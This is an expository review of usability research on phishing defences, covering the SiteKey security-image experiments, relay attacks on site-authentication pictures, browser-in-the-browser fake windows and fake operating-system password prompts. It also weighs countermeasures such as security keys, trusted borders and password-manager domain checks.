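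Miller reported in *Web Wallet* that the spoof rate for existing phishing attacks fell from 63% to 7% in a test of the prototype. The sidebar stopped all of these attacks when people used it, but some people kept typing sensitive information directly into web pages. A new attack that imitated the Web Wallet itself was also effective in the test.

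## The SiteKey experiment: bank customers and the missing picture

The subjects in the toolbar study were protecting an invented employer's passwords, but Schechter and colleagues let some of their participants log in to their own bank accounts. They also tested a security indicator used by several banks, which had each customer choose a picture, displayed it before asking for the password, and told customers not to log in if it was missing.

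### How the picture worked

PassMark Security introduced these site-authentication images in 2004. Bank of America adopted them in June 2005 under the name SiteKey, according to Stone's New York Times report *Study Finds Security Flaws on Web Sites of Major Banks* (2007). eWeek's *Bank of America to Launch ID Theft Protection* (2005) reported that the bank began the rollout in Tennessee and planned to extend it nationwide. The bank had 13.2 million online customers at the time.

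Regulators soon gave other banks a reason to follow. In 2005 a council of US banking regulators concluded that passwords alone did not stop intruders, and it asked banks to find something better by January 2007. Stone reports that banks did not want to make customers install software or carry a device that generates codes. A picture required almost no effort from customers. ING Direct, Vanguard and Yahoo adopted similar systems.

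At Bank of America, a customer enrolled by choosing one of thousands of pictures, writing a short phrase to go with it and setting up three challenge questions, such as their mother's maiden name. After that, each login had four steps:

1. The customer typed a username and submitted it without a password.
2. The bank's server looked for a cookie, a small file it had left on the customer's computer at an earlier login. If it found none, it asked a challenge question.
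3. The server sent a page with the customer's picture and phrase above the password box.
4. The customer checked the picture and phrase, and typed the password only if they were right.

The bank's public pages don't show which picture a customer has chosen, so a simple copy of the login page would lack it. A customer who followed the instructions would then stop logging in.

The banks told customers that the picture proved the site was genuine. Bank of America said that customers who recognised their SiteKey would "know for sure" that they were at the bank's real site, and Vanguard said that customers who saw their image could "safely enter" their password. The system therefore depended on customers refusing to log in without the picture and on fake sites being unable to display it. Schechter and colleagues tested whether customers would refuse.

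### Five errands at the bank

The researchers put up flyers around Harvard offering $25 to "help make online banking better". They recruited 67 customers of a single bank, which they did not name in their paper but Stone identified as Bank of America. Sixty-one were students, none of them in computer science or engineering, and about two-thirds of the participants were 25 or younger.

The researchers divided them into three groups:

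- Nineteen people played a doctor catching up on banking errands on a Sunday afternoon. They used a test account and read its username, password and picture from a sheet of paper.
- Twenty played the same doctor, with an extra paragraph saying that the doctor had chosen the bank for its security features and wanted to keep the password out of the wrong hands.
- Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and nothing in their instructions mentioned security.

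Each participant sat alone in a classroom with a laptop running Internet Explorer 6 and worked through five tasks, one sheet of paper at a time. To avoid collecting private information, the researchers asked questions such as whether the number of pennies in the account balance was odd or even. The first task needed no login. In the second, participants logged in normally and saw every security indicator in its usual place.

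The last three tasks contained signs of an attack, always in the same order. In task three, the password page had no "https" in its address and no padlock. In task four, these were still missing, and a notice that misspelled "maintenance" replaced the picture and phrase. According to the notice, the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature, and customers should contact customer service if their picture did not return within 24 hours. In task five, participants saw a full-page certificate warning copied from a test version of Internet Explorer 7. It recommended closing the page but offered a link to continue.

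A proxy program on the laptop, running between the browser and the bank, made these changes. It recorded whether a participant submitted a password, but not the password itself. It connected to the bank over HTTPS and checked the bank's certificate, out of the participants' sight. The researchers allowed themselves to deceive participants only into thinking they were less safe than they were.

Participants went to the bank's own address, so the domain name was correct throughout and checking it would not have revealed anything wrong. The set-up therefore imitated an attacker who intercepts network traffic, rather than the more common phishing site with a misleading name. A commenter on Andrew Patrick's critique of the study pointed out that phishers rarely used this method, and that participants may have felt safer because they had not followed a link in an email.

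### How many people logged in

The table gives the number of people who entered their password at each stage, out of those whose behaviour the researchers could confirm.

| Sign of attack | Role play | Role play, security primed | Own account | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HTTPS indicators | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| Notice instead of the picture | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 (97%) |
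| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 (53%) |

The totals shrink because the researchers compared the proxy's record with what participants reported and excluded anyone whose case was unclear. They also left those people out of the counts for all later tasks, since they might not have seen the same sequence of clues as the others. The researchers excluded four people from the count for the missing HTTPS indicators. Two had not followed the instructions and never saw the password page, one seems to have reset her login details, and one reported entering a password that the proxy had not recorded. Three more never reached the page where the proxy would have removed their picture.

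The last three exclusions matter more. These participants were using their own accounts and said they had entered their passwords after the warning, but the proxy had no record of it. Including them would put the share of own-account users who continued past the warning between 32% (8 of 25, if none of the three entered a password) and 44% (11 of 25, if all three did). The published figure is 36%.

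Nobody refused to log in when the HTTPS indicators disappeared, and nobody mentioned their absence when asked on the task sheet about difficulties. Ignorance does not fully explain this, because three participants mentioned HTTPS indicators in the final questionnaire while explaining their response to another clue. The researchers caution that the result may not apply to sites without site-authentication images, since customers who have learned to look for a picture may pay less attention to other indicators.

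The warning page was the only sign that stopped many people, but the experiment can't show how much better it works than a missing picture. Everyone who reached the warning had already been shown two other clues, which may have made them suspicious. Internet Explorer 7 was not yet widely used, so few participants had seen such a page before, let alone grown tired of it. The simulation also left out the red address bar that the real browser would have shown anyone who continued. Later field studies measured how people respond to such warnings in their own browsers.

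### Missing the picture or accepting the excuse

The proxy recorded who submitted a password, but the researchers do not report how many of the 58 people who did so had noticed that their picture was missing. The experiment therefore does not establish Stone's claim that most customers "did not notice" when their pictures were absent.

The notice appeared where the picture should have been and explained why the picture was missing. Some participants may have looked for their picture, read the notice and believed it. Leichter (2007), in *man in the middle, SSL*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, took the result to mean that most people will go ahead if a plausible message about a system upgrade replaces the picture.

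The toolbar study makes this reading more likely, because people there invented harmless explanations for suspicious signs, and here the attacker supplied one for them. One reader of *Why Johnny Can't Bank Safely*, a blog post about the experiment, suggested that people have learned to expect websites to be flaky, since images on popular sites often fail to load. A customer who has seen many broken pages and few fraudulent ones has some reason to think a missing picture is a fault.

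But the notice also said that the picture would be back within a day, and the banks had told customers not to log in without it. Customers who remembered this instruction and logged in anyway were overriding the warning, while those who thought the bank had suspended the rule had misunderstood it. Others probably weren't paying attention and went straight to the password box without seeing the notice or realizing that the picture was gone. The counts don't separate these cases. We know only that both of the people who refused to log in gave the missing picture as their reason.

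Gutmann (2017), in *So please tell me. Why is my solution wrong?*, compares site-authentication images to the children's game Simon Says, in which players must obey an order only if it begins with "Simon says". Players lose because an order without the phrase still sounds like an order. Similarly, customers can still enter their password when the picture is missing. A proposed defence against fake browser windows, which marks genuine ones with a secret picture, also relies on users stopping when the picture is absent.

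### Role players and people with their own money at stake

The study also tested whether role play changes how people behave. The researchers scored each participant by the number of clues he or she let pass before first refusing to log in. People using their own accounts scored significantly lower than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037), meaning they behaved more securely.

Almost all of the gap came from the warning page, which 63% of the role players and 36% of the own-account users ignored. The result also depends on how the three own-account users whom the researchers excluded at that stage are counted. If they entered their passwords, as they said, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.1, which is not significant by the usual standard. If they stopped, as the proxy indicated, the p-value falls to about 0.01.

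The comparison with the unprimed role players alone was not significant (p = 0.184). The security-primed group did slightly worse than the unprimed one, though this may well be chance. The researchers suggest that a single paragraph may have been too weak a hint, or that the longer script may have made people feel even more like they were playing a role. A few role players logged in to their own accounts by mistake.

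Role play may therefore have raised attack success rates in the toolbar study and in other experiments with invented customers. We can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, since the effect may differ between scenarios. Schechter and colleagues say the only way to isolate the effect in a study is to repeat the study without role play. They still consider role play useful for comparing two designs, as long as both groups play the same part.

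Role play also cannot explain why people logged in when the HTTPS indicators or their picture were missing. All 27 people who used their own accounts logged in without the indicators, and 23 of 25 did so without the picture. Putting their own accounts at risk seems to have made people more careful mainly when a warning forced them to make a decision.

### Would people do this at home?

Soon after the draft paper appeared, Andrew Patrick agreed in his *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* that any technique requiring customers to notice a change was "bound to have limited success". But he thought the study exaggerated how often people would ignore the signs in real life.

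One of Patrick's objections concerned who took part. Three people refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data. Another five said they could not remember their passwords or the answers to their challenge questions, which he suspected might have been a polite excuse. The study may therefore have lost its most cautious volunteers before it began.

The researchers anticipated part of this in the paper, where they argue that the three who refused would have been a small minority even if all of them had withheld their passwords. If we add those three to the own-account group as people who refused to log in without their picture, 23 of 28 (82%) still entered their passwords, which supports their argument. Adding all eight gives 23 of 33, or 70%. In *Not The Emperor's New Security Studies* (2007), Allan Schiffman, a colleague of Dhamija's who had reviewed the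 paper, objected to adding any of them. He argued that someone who doesn't want researchers to see their bank balance doesn't necessarily check for a picture, and that people really do forget passwords.

Patrick worried most about the pressure on participants to please the researchers and finish their tasks. They had come to help improve online banking, the task sheets told them to log in, and the facilitators would not answer questions once the tasks had begun. He also thought that students in a Harvard classroom would defer to the researchers' authority, and that people more readily accept a risk that rises step by step than a large one presented all at once.

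The researchers acknowledge several of these pressures. They write that participants may have felt safer in a university than in an internet café, and may have felt obliged to finish in return for the $25, although they could stop at any time and keep the money. They also list influences that could have made participants more cautious. Participants knew they were being observed and may have guessed that the study was about security. At home, a person with a bill to pay may want to log in much more than a volunteer who has to find out whether a number is odd or even.

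The warning page provides a partial test of Patrick's argument. The same people, in the same room and under the same pressure to finish, refused to continue in 14 of 22 cases when using their own accounts. So people could refuse despite the pressure. It could still have led someone who was only slightly uneasy about a missing picture to continue, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

Patrick also complained that the researchers never checked whether participants thought they were taking a risk. Most people had never been harmed by logging in somewhere without these signs, and many genuine banks did not use pictures at all. Schiffman replied that this was the point of the study, because a sign doesn't work if customers don't know that its absence is dangerous. That is a good answer to whether the pictures protected people, but it does little to explain why they failed. The reason matters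 because a customer who saw no danger needs a different remedy from one who saw it and went ahead.

Patrick proposed a better design, in which participants would prepare an investment plan and log in to their bank only to list their assets. Each would log in just once, so that the clues could not build on one another. He also wanted participants from the general public.

### The larger online study

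Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, addressed some of these objections with an experiment that people joined from home. In April and May 2013 they recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test the direct deposits of a new online bank. The bank was fictitious but closely resembled a real one.

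Participants chose a picture and wrote a caption when they signed up. Over at least five days they received five emails, each announcing a deposit, and logged in each time to report the amount. They kept the "deposits" as their pay. The instructions on every login page were to email the bank, and not enter a password, if they did not recognise the picture and caption. At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture for five minutes, and the researchers recorded who entered a password during that time.

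The researchers randomly assigned most participants to one of nine versions of the login page. They recruited the rest separately for three conditions that changed the study itself, for example by doubling the pay.

| Version | Entered password without the picture |
|---|---|
| Standard picture and caption | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Picture with nine times the area | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| Blinking picture | 24 of 42 (57%) |
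| Had to click on the picture | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| Had to copy a random word from the picture | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Had to copy the caption | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Uploaded their own picture | 33 of 40 (83%) |
| Uploaded their own picture, which blinked and which they had to click | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| No caption | 32 of 41 (78%) |
| Two logins instead of five | 26 of 38 (68%) |
| Double pay | 35 of 45 (78%) |
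| Warned about attacks on banks | 30 of 44 (68%) |
| All versions | 352 of 482 (73%) |

Only the blinking picture differed significantly from the standard one (p = 0.044), and Lee and Bauer recommend that banks consider it. The evidence is weak, because with 11 comparisons at least one has a good chance of reaching significance by luck, and the version that combined blinking with two other features did no better than the standard picture. Making people copy a word or caption mainly annoyed them. The researchers suspect that some participants were glad to skip the copying when the picture was "under maintenance".

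The study confirms that most people log in without their picture, including people outside a university using their own computers. It doesn't confirm the Harvard study's figure of 92%. In the standard version, which is the closest comparison, 75% entered their passwords. The gap could be due to chance, since there were only 25 own-account users in the Harvard study and 40 people here. The true rate for the Harvard group could plausibly have been anywhere from 75% to 98%.

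Lee and Bauer's participants were not logging in to real accounts with real money. A few said they would have been more careful at their own bank, and one said, in effect, that they would never do this with their actual account. The figures also exclude 87 of the 569 people who signed up, because they did not finish. Some of them may have left because the missing picture alarmed them. Even if all 87 had refused to log in for that reason, 62% of those who signed up would still have entered their passwords.

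Inattention alone is unlikely to explain the result. In the standard version, only 3 of the 40 participants agreed in the exit survey that they had not looked at the picture before entering their password, yet 30 of the 40 entered it when the picture was gone. So at least 27 people logged in without the picture and did not admit to ignoring it. People may overstate their care in such answers, and the question was about their logins in general, not the last one. But many participants also emailed the researchers to ask whether they should log in despite the maintenance image, so at least those people had seen it.

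*The Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking* (Lee, Bauer and Mazurek, 2015), the journal version, adds a comparison based on password strength. Most participants in both groups logged in without the picture, about 65% of those with stronger passwords and 80% of those with weaker ones. People who are careful about one kind of security may be more careful about another.

An earlier experiment by Herzberg and Margulies, which Lee and Bauer describe, had a very different result. About 60% of users detected a fake login page that lacked their picture. These users were computer science students who knew that attacks would come and could earn bonus points towards their course grades for spotting them. The researchers also excluded the 26% who had not tried. Herzberg and Margulies credited their login page, which made users click on the picture, but the same requirement made no difference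 in Lee and Bauer's study. The students' motivation and the advance warning are more likely to explain the high detection rate.

### The right picture on the wrong site

An attacker who obtains the picture from the bank can fool even a customer who never logs in without seeing it. Challenge/Response Labs' *Why SiteKey Can't Save You* (2006) described this weakness for a general audience before the Harvard experiment. In April 2007, Soghoian and Jakobsson published a video of a working demonstration in *A Deceit-Augmented Man In The Middle Attack Against Bank of America's SiteKey*.

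When the customer types a username into the fake site, the attacker's server passes it to the real bank. The bank does not recognise the server, so it asks a challenge question, which the fake site shows the customer. Once the server has passed on the correct answer, the bank sends the customer's picture and phrase, and the fake site displays them above a password box.

Only the bank's own site could read the cookie on a customer's computer, and a marketing executive at PassMark had said this made such an attack impossible. But the bank also had to let customers log in from computers without the cookie, such as a new computer or one in an internet café, and the attacker uses that same login route.

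The fake page shows the same picture as the real one, so looking at it more closely does not help. A larger or blinking picture would not help either, because the attacker can relay that too. The two pages are indistinguishable by their pictures, so the banks' promise that customers could be sure of the site when they saw their picture was false.

The browser's address bar and HTTPS indicators can reveal a relay. A relay on a phishing site has the wrong domain name, and a network relay that uses the bank's own domain name lacks HTTPS unless the attacker has a certificate that the browser accepts. A smaller clue is an unexpected challenge question on the page, which might make customers suspicious because they don't normally have to answer one on their own computers. But they would see the same question on the real site after deleting their cookies.

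So customers who rely on the picture still have to check the address and the connection, and once they have checked those correctly, the picture adds little. It can help against a phisher who doesn't relay it, but only if the customer reacts when it is missing.

The Harvard experiment had in effect already included a simple relay. In task three, participants saw their correct picture on a page delivered through a proxy, without HTTPS, and all 63 entered their passwords. Some might have hesitated without the picture, but the experiment had no group without pictures for comparison. One participant described being reassured in this way. He ignored the browser's warning page, saw "the proper" picture behind it and entered his password. The researchers conclude that the pictures may lead people to disregard other signs. This is plausible, given what the banks had told their customers, but the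 only direct evidence is this participant's comment.

The relay also depends on customers answering a challenge question on the wrong site. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009), in *Conditioned-safe Ceremonies and a User Study of an Application to Web Authentication*, tested an alternative in which customers registered a new computer by email. In simulated attacks on 200 users outside the laboratory, email registration was significantly more secure than challenge questions. The researchers tried to make users' habitual action safe, so that security depended less on what users noticed.

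### What became of SiteKey

Bank of America and its supplier disputed the importance of the relay attack more than the attack itself. In *False security* (Soghoian, 2007), an executive at RSA Security, which had bought PassMark, says that the picture was only the most visible part of a system that also looked for fraud behind the scenes. The bank might notice, for example, that hundreds of customers' pictures were going to the same computer. Soghoian and Jakobsson had already argued that an attacker could spread the requests over many machines. A spokeswoman for the bank told Soghoian that SiteKey was one of several protections, but would not comment on whether its promise to customers was misleading.

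Schechter told Stone that he would advise a bank to wait for something better. The reader who commented on Patrick's essay disagreed, arguing that pictures are cheap and could be a bargain if they prevented even 8% of the losses from phishing. But 8% is the share of customers who refused to log in when the picture was missing, so the argument is fair only if phishers keep leaving it out. A phishing site that relays the picture from the bank can show it to customers.

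Banks eventually replaced the pictures with other security measures because criminals were catching on, Consumerist reported. Bank of America now uses fingerprint or face recognition on phones, and security keys on the web, according to *Bank of America*, a page from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard for both. A security key is a small device that answers a login request with a cryptographic signature. The browser includes the site's domain name in what the key signs, so the real bank rejects a signature made on a look-alike site, even if the customer never looks at the address.

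## Fake browser windows: an attack that looking may not expose

People who type passwords have to check the domain name themselves, which a security key would do for them, and a picture-in-picture attack shows them a false address bar. Dhamija and colleagues fooled 18 of 22 participants with imitation browser chrome, but their method depended on a peculiarity of Firefox. Jackson and colleagues built their fake browser in JavaScript, the usual language for programming web pages, so a phisher could have used the same method against users of almost any browser.

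### A browser inside the browser

In September 2006, 27 people, nearly all from the Seattle area, took part in what the invitation called a study of online banking. Their average age was 47, and all of them used Internet Explorer as their main browser. They first logged in to PayPal and Bank of the West with invented passwords to learn what the real sites looked like. Then they opened 12 numbered links in random order. Like the participants in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment, they imagined that each link had come in an email and decided whether the site was legitimate or a spoof.

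The researchers also tested extended-validation certificates, which required more thorough checks than ordinary certificates and turned Internet Explorer's address bar green. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The trained group saw green bars on the genuine sites and read the part of the browser's help file that explained the green bar and phishing warnings. The untrained group saw the green bars without any explanation, and the control group saw no green bars.

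Three of the 12 pages displayed a fake Internet Explorer window that appeared to show the real site. Its address bar looked realistic, clicking its padlock opened false certificate details, and its fake phishing filter showed the site as not suspicious. Participants could follow links in the window, close it or drag it, though not beyond the edge of the page that contained it. One fake had a silver frame, like the real windows on that computer, while the other two had blue frames that didn't match.

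The other fakes were homograph attacks and a site with a numeric address. The browser showed a yellow "suspicious page" warning for two of the homograph attacks, paypai.com and paypa1.com. It blocked the numeric site and turned the address bar red.

| Type of fake | Judged legitimate |
|---|---|
| Fake window with a matching frame | 63% |
| Fake window with a mismatched frame | 63% |
| Look-alike domain, no warning | 48% |
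| Look-alike domain, yellow warning | 11% |
| Numeric address, blocked by the browser | 0% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the fake windows were as effective as the look-alike domains. The fake windows may have been more effective, but 27 people are too few to tell. For the matching window, 63% is 17 of the 27 people, which is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 78%.

The colour of the frame made no difference. Most participants struggled to see the mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. The researchers suspect that people were used to mismatched windows because programs such as iTunes had their own window designs.

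Only three people rejected all three fake windows. Two of them tried something the fakes did not support, such as right-clicking or opening the advanced certificate details, and grew suspicious when nothing happened. The third refused to call any pop-up window legitimate. That rule works against fake windows, but it also rules out genuine sites that open in a new window, as some did in this study. None of the three seems to have relied on a visible flaw in the fakes.

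Most participants accepted the fake browser windows when asked to imagine arriving from an email. This is some evidence against the view of Hallam-Baker (2007), who worked for the certificate authority VeriSign and did not see how anyone could take "a browser in a browser launched from an email" for the real thing, despite sometimes mistaking a screen capture for a browser. But participants had only imagined the email, and the genuine sites that opened in new windows may have made an extra window seem normal.

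### More trust after reading the help file

The help file made people more trusting. Many participants were suspicious of a genuine PayPal page because it asked for a password without a username. The trained group, which had read the help file, was more likely than the other two groups to correctly accept this page. But it was also more likely than the control group to accept the fake windows (p = 0.042). The difference from the untrained group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

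Several trained participants had concluded from the help file that every phishing page would trigger a warning. When no warning appeared, they assumed the page was safe and ignored the missing green bar. The researchers blame this misunderstanding for the trained group's results, which seems plausible, and they advise against documentation that makes a phishing filter sound perfect.

The warnings seemed to work when they appeared. People who accepted a page despite a warning said they had not noticed it. But the comparison between 48% and 11% makes the effect look more certain than it is, because the pages with warnings imitated PayPal and those without imitated Bank of the West. More than half of the participants had used PayPal, and none had heard of the bank. The researchers also describe their results as an upper bound on how well the indicators work, because participants had been told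 to look for fakes.

### Why suspicion alone cannot help

Suppose a genuine window and a fake one produce exactly the same picture, and a viewer must judge from the picture alone. If the viewer accepts a share *a* of genuine windows, they will also accept the same share of fakes in the long run, because nothing in the picture distinguishes the two.

The viewer can make two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of fakes that the viewer accepts, which is *a*. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine windows that the viewer rejects, which is 1 − *a*. Their sum is always

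*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1.

If fake and genuine windows look identical, a viewer who accepts 63% of the fakes will also reject 37% of the genuine windows. A more suspicious viewer who accepts only 20% of the fakes will reject 80% of the genuine windows. If half of the windows are fake, both viewers will be right half the time, the same as if they tossed a coin. This also holds for a group of viewers with different habits, using their average acceptance rate, and for a program that sees only the picture.

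Such a viewer can still choose which mistake to make more often. Let *q* be the share of windows that are fake, *L* the loss from accepting a fake, and *C* the cost of rejecting a genuine window. The expected cost per window is

*qaL* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)*C*.

This changes at a constant rate as *a* rises, so the least harmful policy is either to accept every window or to reject every window. If one window in 1,000 is fake, accepting them all does less harm unless a stolen password is more than 999 times as harmful as an abandoned login. Most people see far more genuine login windows than fake ones, so it may be reasonable for them to accept every window that looks right, although they will then never catch a perfect fake.

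Ye, Smith and Anthony (2005), in *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, stated the problem more generally. A browser displays some things to inform the user about a site and others because the site's code specifies them. Spoofing is possible as long as people can mistake the second kind for the first. Dhamija and Tygar call a similar idea the general purpose graphics property. CommerceNet summarised it as meaning that a phishing site can display anything a legitimate site can.

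If the two error rates add up to clearly less than 100%, viewers must have had some information that separated the real pages from the fakes. *Through the Frosted Glass* (2014) reports a survey that collected about 3,000 judgments of whether a page was secure. The fakes included pages with an imitation green bar. Among people who answered yes or no, 39% called these fakes secure and 44% called the genuine pages insecure. The total is 83%, so respondents could tell the two apart, but only slightly.

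The equal-acceptance argument applies only if people judge by appearance alone and the whole screen looks the same whether the window is real or fake. Neither condition held in Jackson and colleagues' experiment, because participants could test the windows and the screen showed more than the fake. The 63% figure therefore does not show that participants had no information.

### Clear cues, faint cues and no cues

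The real browser window, with its own address bar, remained visible around the fake one. Participants who knew that a web page can draw a window could have recognized the fake by reading the outer address. Because this cue was clear, some of the failures were due to inattention or misunderstanding.

But many people don't know which parts of the screen to trust. In *Who am I Talking to?*, Harbach and Johnson (2026) surveyed 4,400 Chrome users in the United States. Each person saw four screenshots, each with one part highlighted, and said who was responsible for that part. They were right 55% of the time on computers and 53% on phones, even though nothing in the screenshots was fake.

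Chrome normally draws its permission prompts so that they overlap the address bar, which a web page cannot do. Across seven versions of the prompt, some of which did not overlap the bar, between 25% and 37% of people gave the right answer, and position had no significant effect. Logos mattered more. On computers, 69% correctly attributed a sign-in prompt to Chrome when it displayed a Google logo, but only 37% did when it displayed an Apple logo. People were relying on the weaker evidence, because an attacker can copy a logo.

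Other cues are visible but faint, like the gap between the two v's of bankofthevvest.com. Internet Explorer's address bar showed the gap, but its certificate window used a different typeface that hid it. One participant checked the domain name in the certificate window instead of the address bar and was fooled.

There was also a faint sign that the windows were fake. Windows XP brightens only the active window's title bar, but participants saw two windows with bright title bars, one inside the other. Jackson and colleagues call this distinction subtle and hard to remember. It is unreasonable to expect ordinary users to notice such details, though a browser designer could make them more obvious.

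In an earlier demonstration for Netscape and Internet Explorer, Ye and colleagues came close to producing the hardest case, a fake with no cue at all. They could not convincingly cover the browser's real address bar, or replace it while leaving the other bars in place. But a script could open a new window with every bar turned off, and the page could then show pictures of the bars in their place. The browser sent its name and operating system to the server, so the attacker knew which pictures to use. The buttons lit up when the mouse passed over them, and in the Netscape version, double-clicking the security icon opened a false certificate window.

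The attack left no real address bar for a careful user to read, but the imitation had small flaws. For example, the false certificate window had three buttons in its corner instead of one, and the script could not retrieve the user's browsing history for the address bar's drop-down menu. An attacker could hide some of these flaws, and most users would not know to look for the rest.

Many sites now let visitors sign in with a Google, Facebook or Apple account, which has made even the outer address bar less useful. A small browser window opens for the password. Kaspersky's *Browser-in-the-browser attacks* reports that criminals now draw this window inside their own pages, with the correct address in its fake address bar. The outer address belongs to a different site from Google or Facebook in a genuine login too, so a visitor with no reason to distrust that site gains little from reading it.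 People now expect to see a browser window on top of a web page, which also weakens Hallam-Baker's objection.

### Password windows drawn by a web page

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' study were looking for fakes, and their own passwords were not at risk. In *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (2012), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested people who weren't expecting a fake or a security study. The researchers imitated the windows where Windows and Mac OS users enter their computer password.

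The researchers paid 504 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to review three online games. They told the workers that all three games were on outside websites, but they secretly ran the third site themselves. Most participants who opened that site read that the game needed Microsoft's Silverlight or Apple's QuickTime, whichever came from the maker of their operating system. A few seconds later, the page drew a fake system window asking for a username and password. Some Windows users instead saw a general login request in the name of their browser.

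The researchers could not ethically collect or test the passwords, so the page recorded only how many characters people typed. A survey then asked whether the password was real. If someone said no, the survey asked whether the researchers could look at what they had typed, which gave people who had lied a reason to admit it.

In all, 142 people typed something into the password box, and 95 (19% of all participants) admitted it was their real password. Another nine denied it but would not let the researchers see what they had typed. If all nine were lying, the share would be 21%.

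The most effective fake imitated User Account Control, the Windows prompt that appears before software is installed. Of the 192 people in the groups assigned to it, 57 (30%) entered their real passwords. So did 17 of the 93 (18%) assigned to the general login window, and fewer than one in ten of those assigned to the Mac versions. The researchers had put more work into the Windows fakes, so this difference does not show that Mac users are more careful. In a follow-up, 41 of 199 people (21%) entered their real passwords into one version of the User Account Control fake.

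Most people did not enter a password, but many of them had not recognized the window as fake. When the researchers gave 356 of these people a list of possible reasons, only 173 (49%) ticked the statement that the window was trying to steal their password. More of them (209) worried that the software might harm their computer or steal information, though it supposedly came from the company that made their operating system, and 180 did not know which password they were being asked for. A more appealing offer or a clearer request might have persuaded some of them to enter one. The list may also have suggested the idea of theft, so even the 49% may be too high.

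Users could detect the fakes in several ways. A genuine User Account Control window dims the rest of the screen, but the researchers left out the dimming because a web page can dim only its own area, so users had to notice that something was missing, as in the SiteKey experiment. The username box was also empty, although Windows and Mac OS often fill it in. Some Mac users knew that the real window appears in the centre of the screen, and some Windows users knew that their computers never asked for a password before installing software. One Mac user displayed all the open windows side by side and saw that the password window was not among them.

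A later field study tested the same kind of deception on users of password managers, programs that store people's passwords and fill them in. Many are browser extensions, which mostly display their windows on top of the web page, where the page can draw an imitation. *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions* (Anliker, Lain and Capkun, 2025) describes a simulated phishing campaign with 29,800 participants, in which the researchers detected more than 400 installed copies of the password managers they studied. The phishing site displayed a fake locked password manager, and more than 30% of the detected users typed in their master password, which unlocks all the others. For one product, the figure was 58%.

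Even the genuine window of this kind of password manager appears below the line of death, so its users have already learned to trust a window there.

### Testing the window

A user can expose many fake windows by doing something that a web page cannot imitate, and the best test is to drag the window beyond the edge of the page. A genuine window will keep moving across the screen, while one drawn by the page stops at the edge. Dragging the window only inside the page does not prove it is genuine, because the JavaScript fake in Jackson and colleagues' experiment could also be dragged there.

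Other tests are less reliable. A drawn window cannot be maximised to fill the screen, but neither can some legitimate pop-ups. The two participants who found missing features were partly lucky, because a more thorough attacker could have added a right-click menu. Dragging also fails to expose a fake that fills an entire real window, like Ye and colleagues' imitation, because the operating system will move that window normally.

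The equal-acceptance argument does not apply to these tests because they produce a second picture, which differs between the real window and the fake. But the user has to think of running the test, and people seldom test a window they do not already suspect.

### A secret shared with the browser

Dynamic Security Skins, a proposal by Dhamija and Tygar, gives the browser a dedicated window for usernames and passwords. The user's own photograph covers this window, including its text boxes. An attacker does not know which photograph to draw, so a fake window looks different from the real one. As Dhamija explains in *Trustworthy User Interface Design*, the remote server also generates a new abstract image for each transaction, which the user can check to confirm the server's identity.

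Unlike a SiteKey picture, the photograph never comes from the bank, so an attacker cannot obtain it by relaying the login. But the user still has to stop logging in when the photograph is missing, and most people in the SiteKey experiment did not stop when their picture was missing.

People must also remember what their secret looks like. *Look Before You Leap* (2020) tested personal symbols and characters for browsers used in virtual reality. Participants were very unlikely to continue when they saw a completely wrong character, but somewhat likely to continue when only its colour was wrong. Even when they saw the right character, they were only somewhat likely to continue, because they did not trust their memory. One asked to see her true symbol next to the one on the screen so she could compare them.

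Ye and colleagues modified a browser to help users spot fake windows without having to remember a secret. The browser drew thick borders around its windows and switched the style of all the borders together at random moments. A page could draw a border, but it could not predict when to change it. If the borders switched every half-second, a fake window that guessed each time would stay in step for five seconds about once in 1,024 attempts.

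The researchers tested the borders on 37 students. In the most successful arrangement, where a small reference window stayed open for comparison, 89% correctly identified the trusted window and 89% correctly identified untrusted ones. The two error rates add up to 22%, far below the 100% expected if trusted and untrusted windows looked identical. But the researchers had just explained the borders and asked the students to watch the windows for five seconds. The result shows that people can read the signal, but not whether they would check it while trying to read their email.

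### Reserved keys and screen areas

The operating system can also reserve an input that no web page can intercept. Windows itself always responds to Ctrl+Alt+Delete, whatever program is running. Anyone who presses these keys before typing the computer's password can be sure that a web page did not draw the password window. The gesture in the Windows 8 attack that Lawrence described gave no such protection, because the page could intercept it.

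The weakness is that an attacker can make a fake window that doesn't ask users to press the keys. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues point out that Windows does not tell users to refuse password requests that skip this step, and that legitimate programs often skip it too. They also cite a field test of similar measures for website logins. None came close to being foolproof, even though participants knew the researchers were testing how well they protected their passwords and had an incentive to protect them.

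A reserved screen area, by contrast, displays information that only the trusted software can put there. The address bar was meant to be such an area, but a page can draw a fake one. A separate light or small screen would be harder to imitate because web pages can't control it. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues consider dedicated hardware impractical because it costs money, takes up space and would require manufacturers to redesign many devices.

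The researchers suggest combining a reserved key with a shared secret. Users would press the keys first and then expect to see the picture that serves as their secret. If a fake window did not ask for the keys, the missing picture might remind users to press them. If an excuse appeared in place of the picture, users could press the keys to check. The researchers had not tested this idea, and they argue that it would fail unless operating systems stopped asking for passwords in ordinary windows, because people learn from each such request to answer the next one.

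### Software that reads the domain name

A password manager can compare the domain name the browser has actually connected to with the one saved with the password. If the names differ, it does not offer to fill in the password. A false address bar has no effect on this check, which does not depend on what the page displays.

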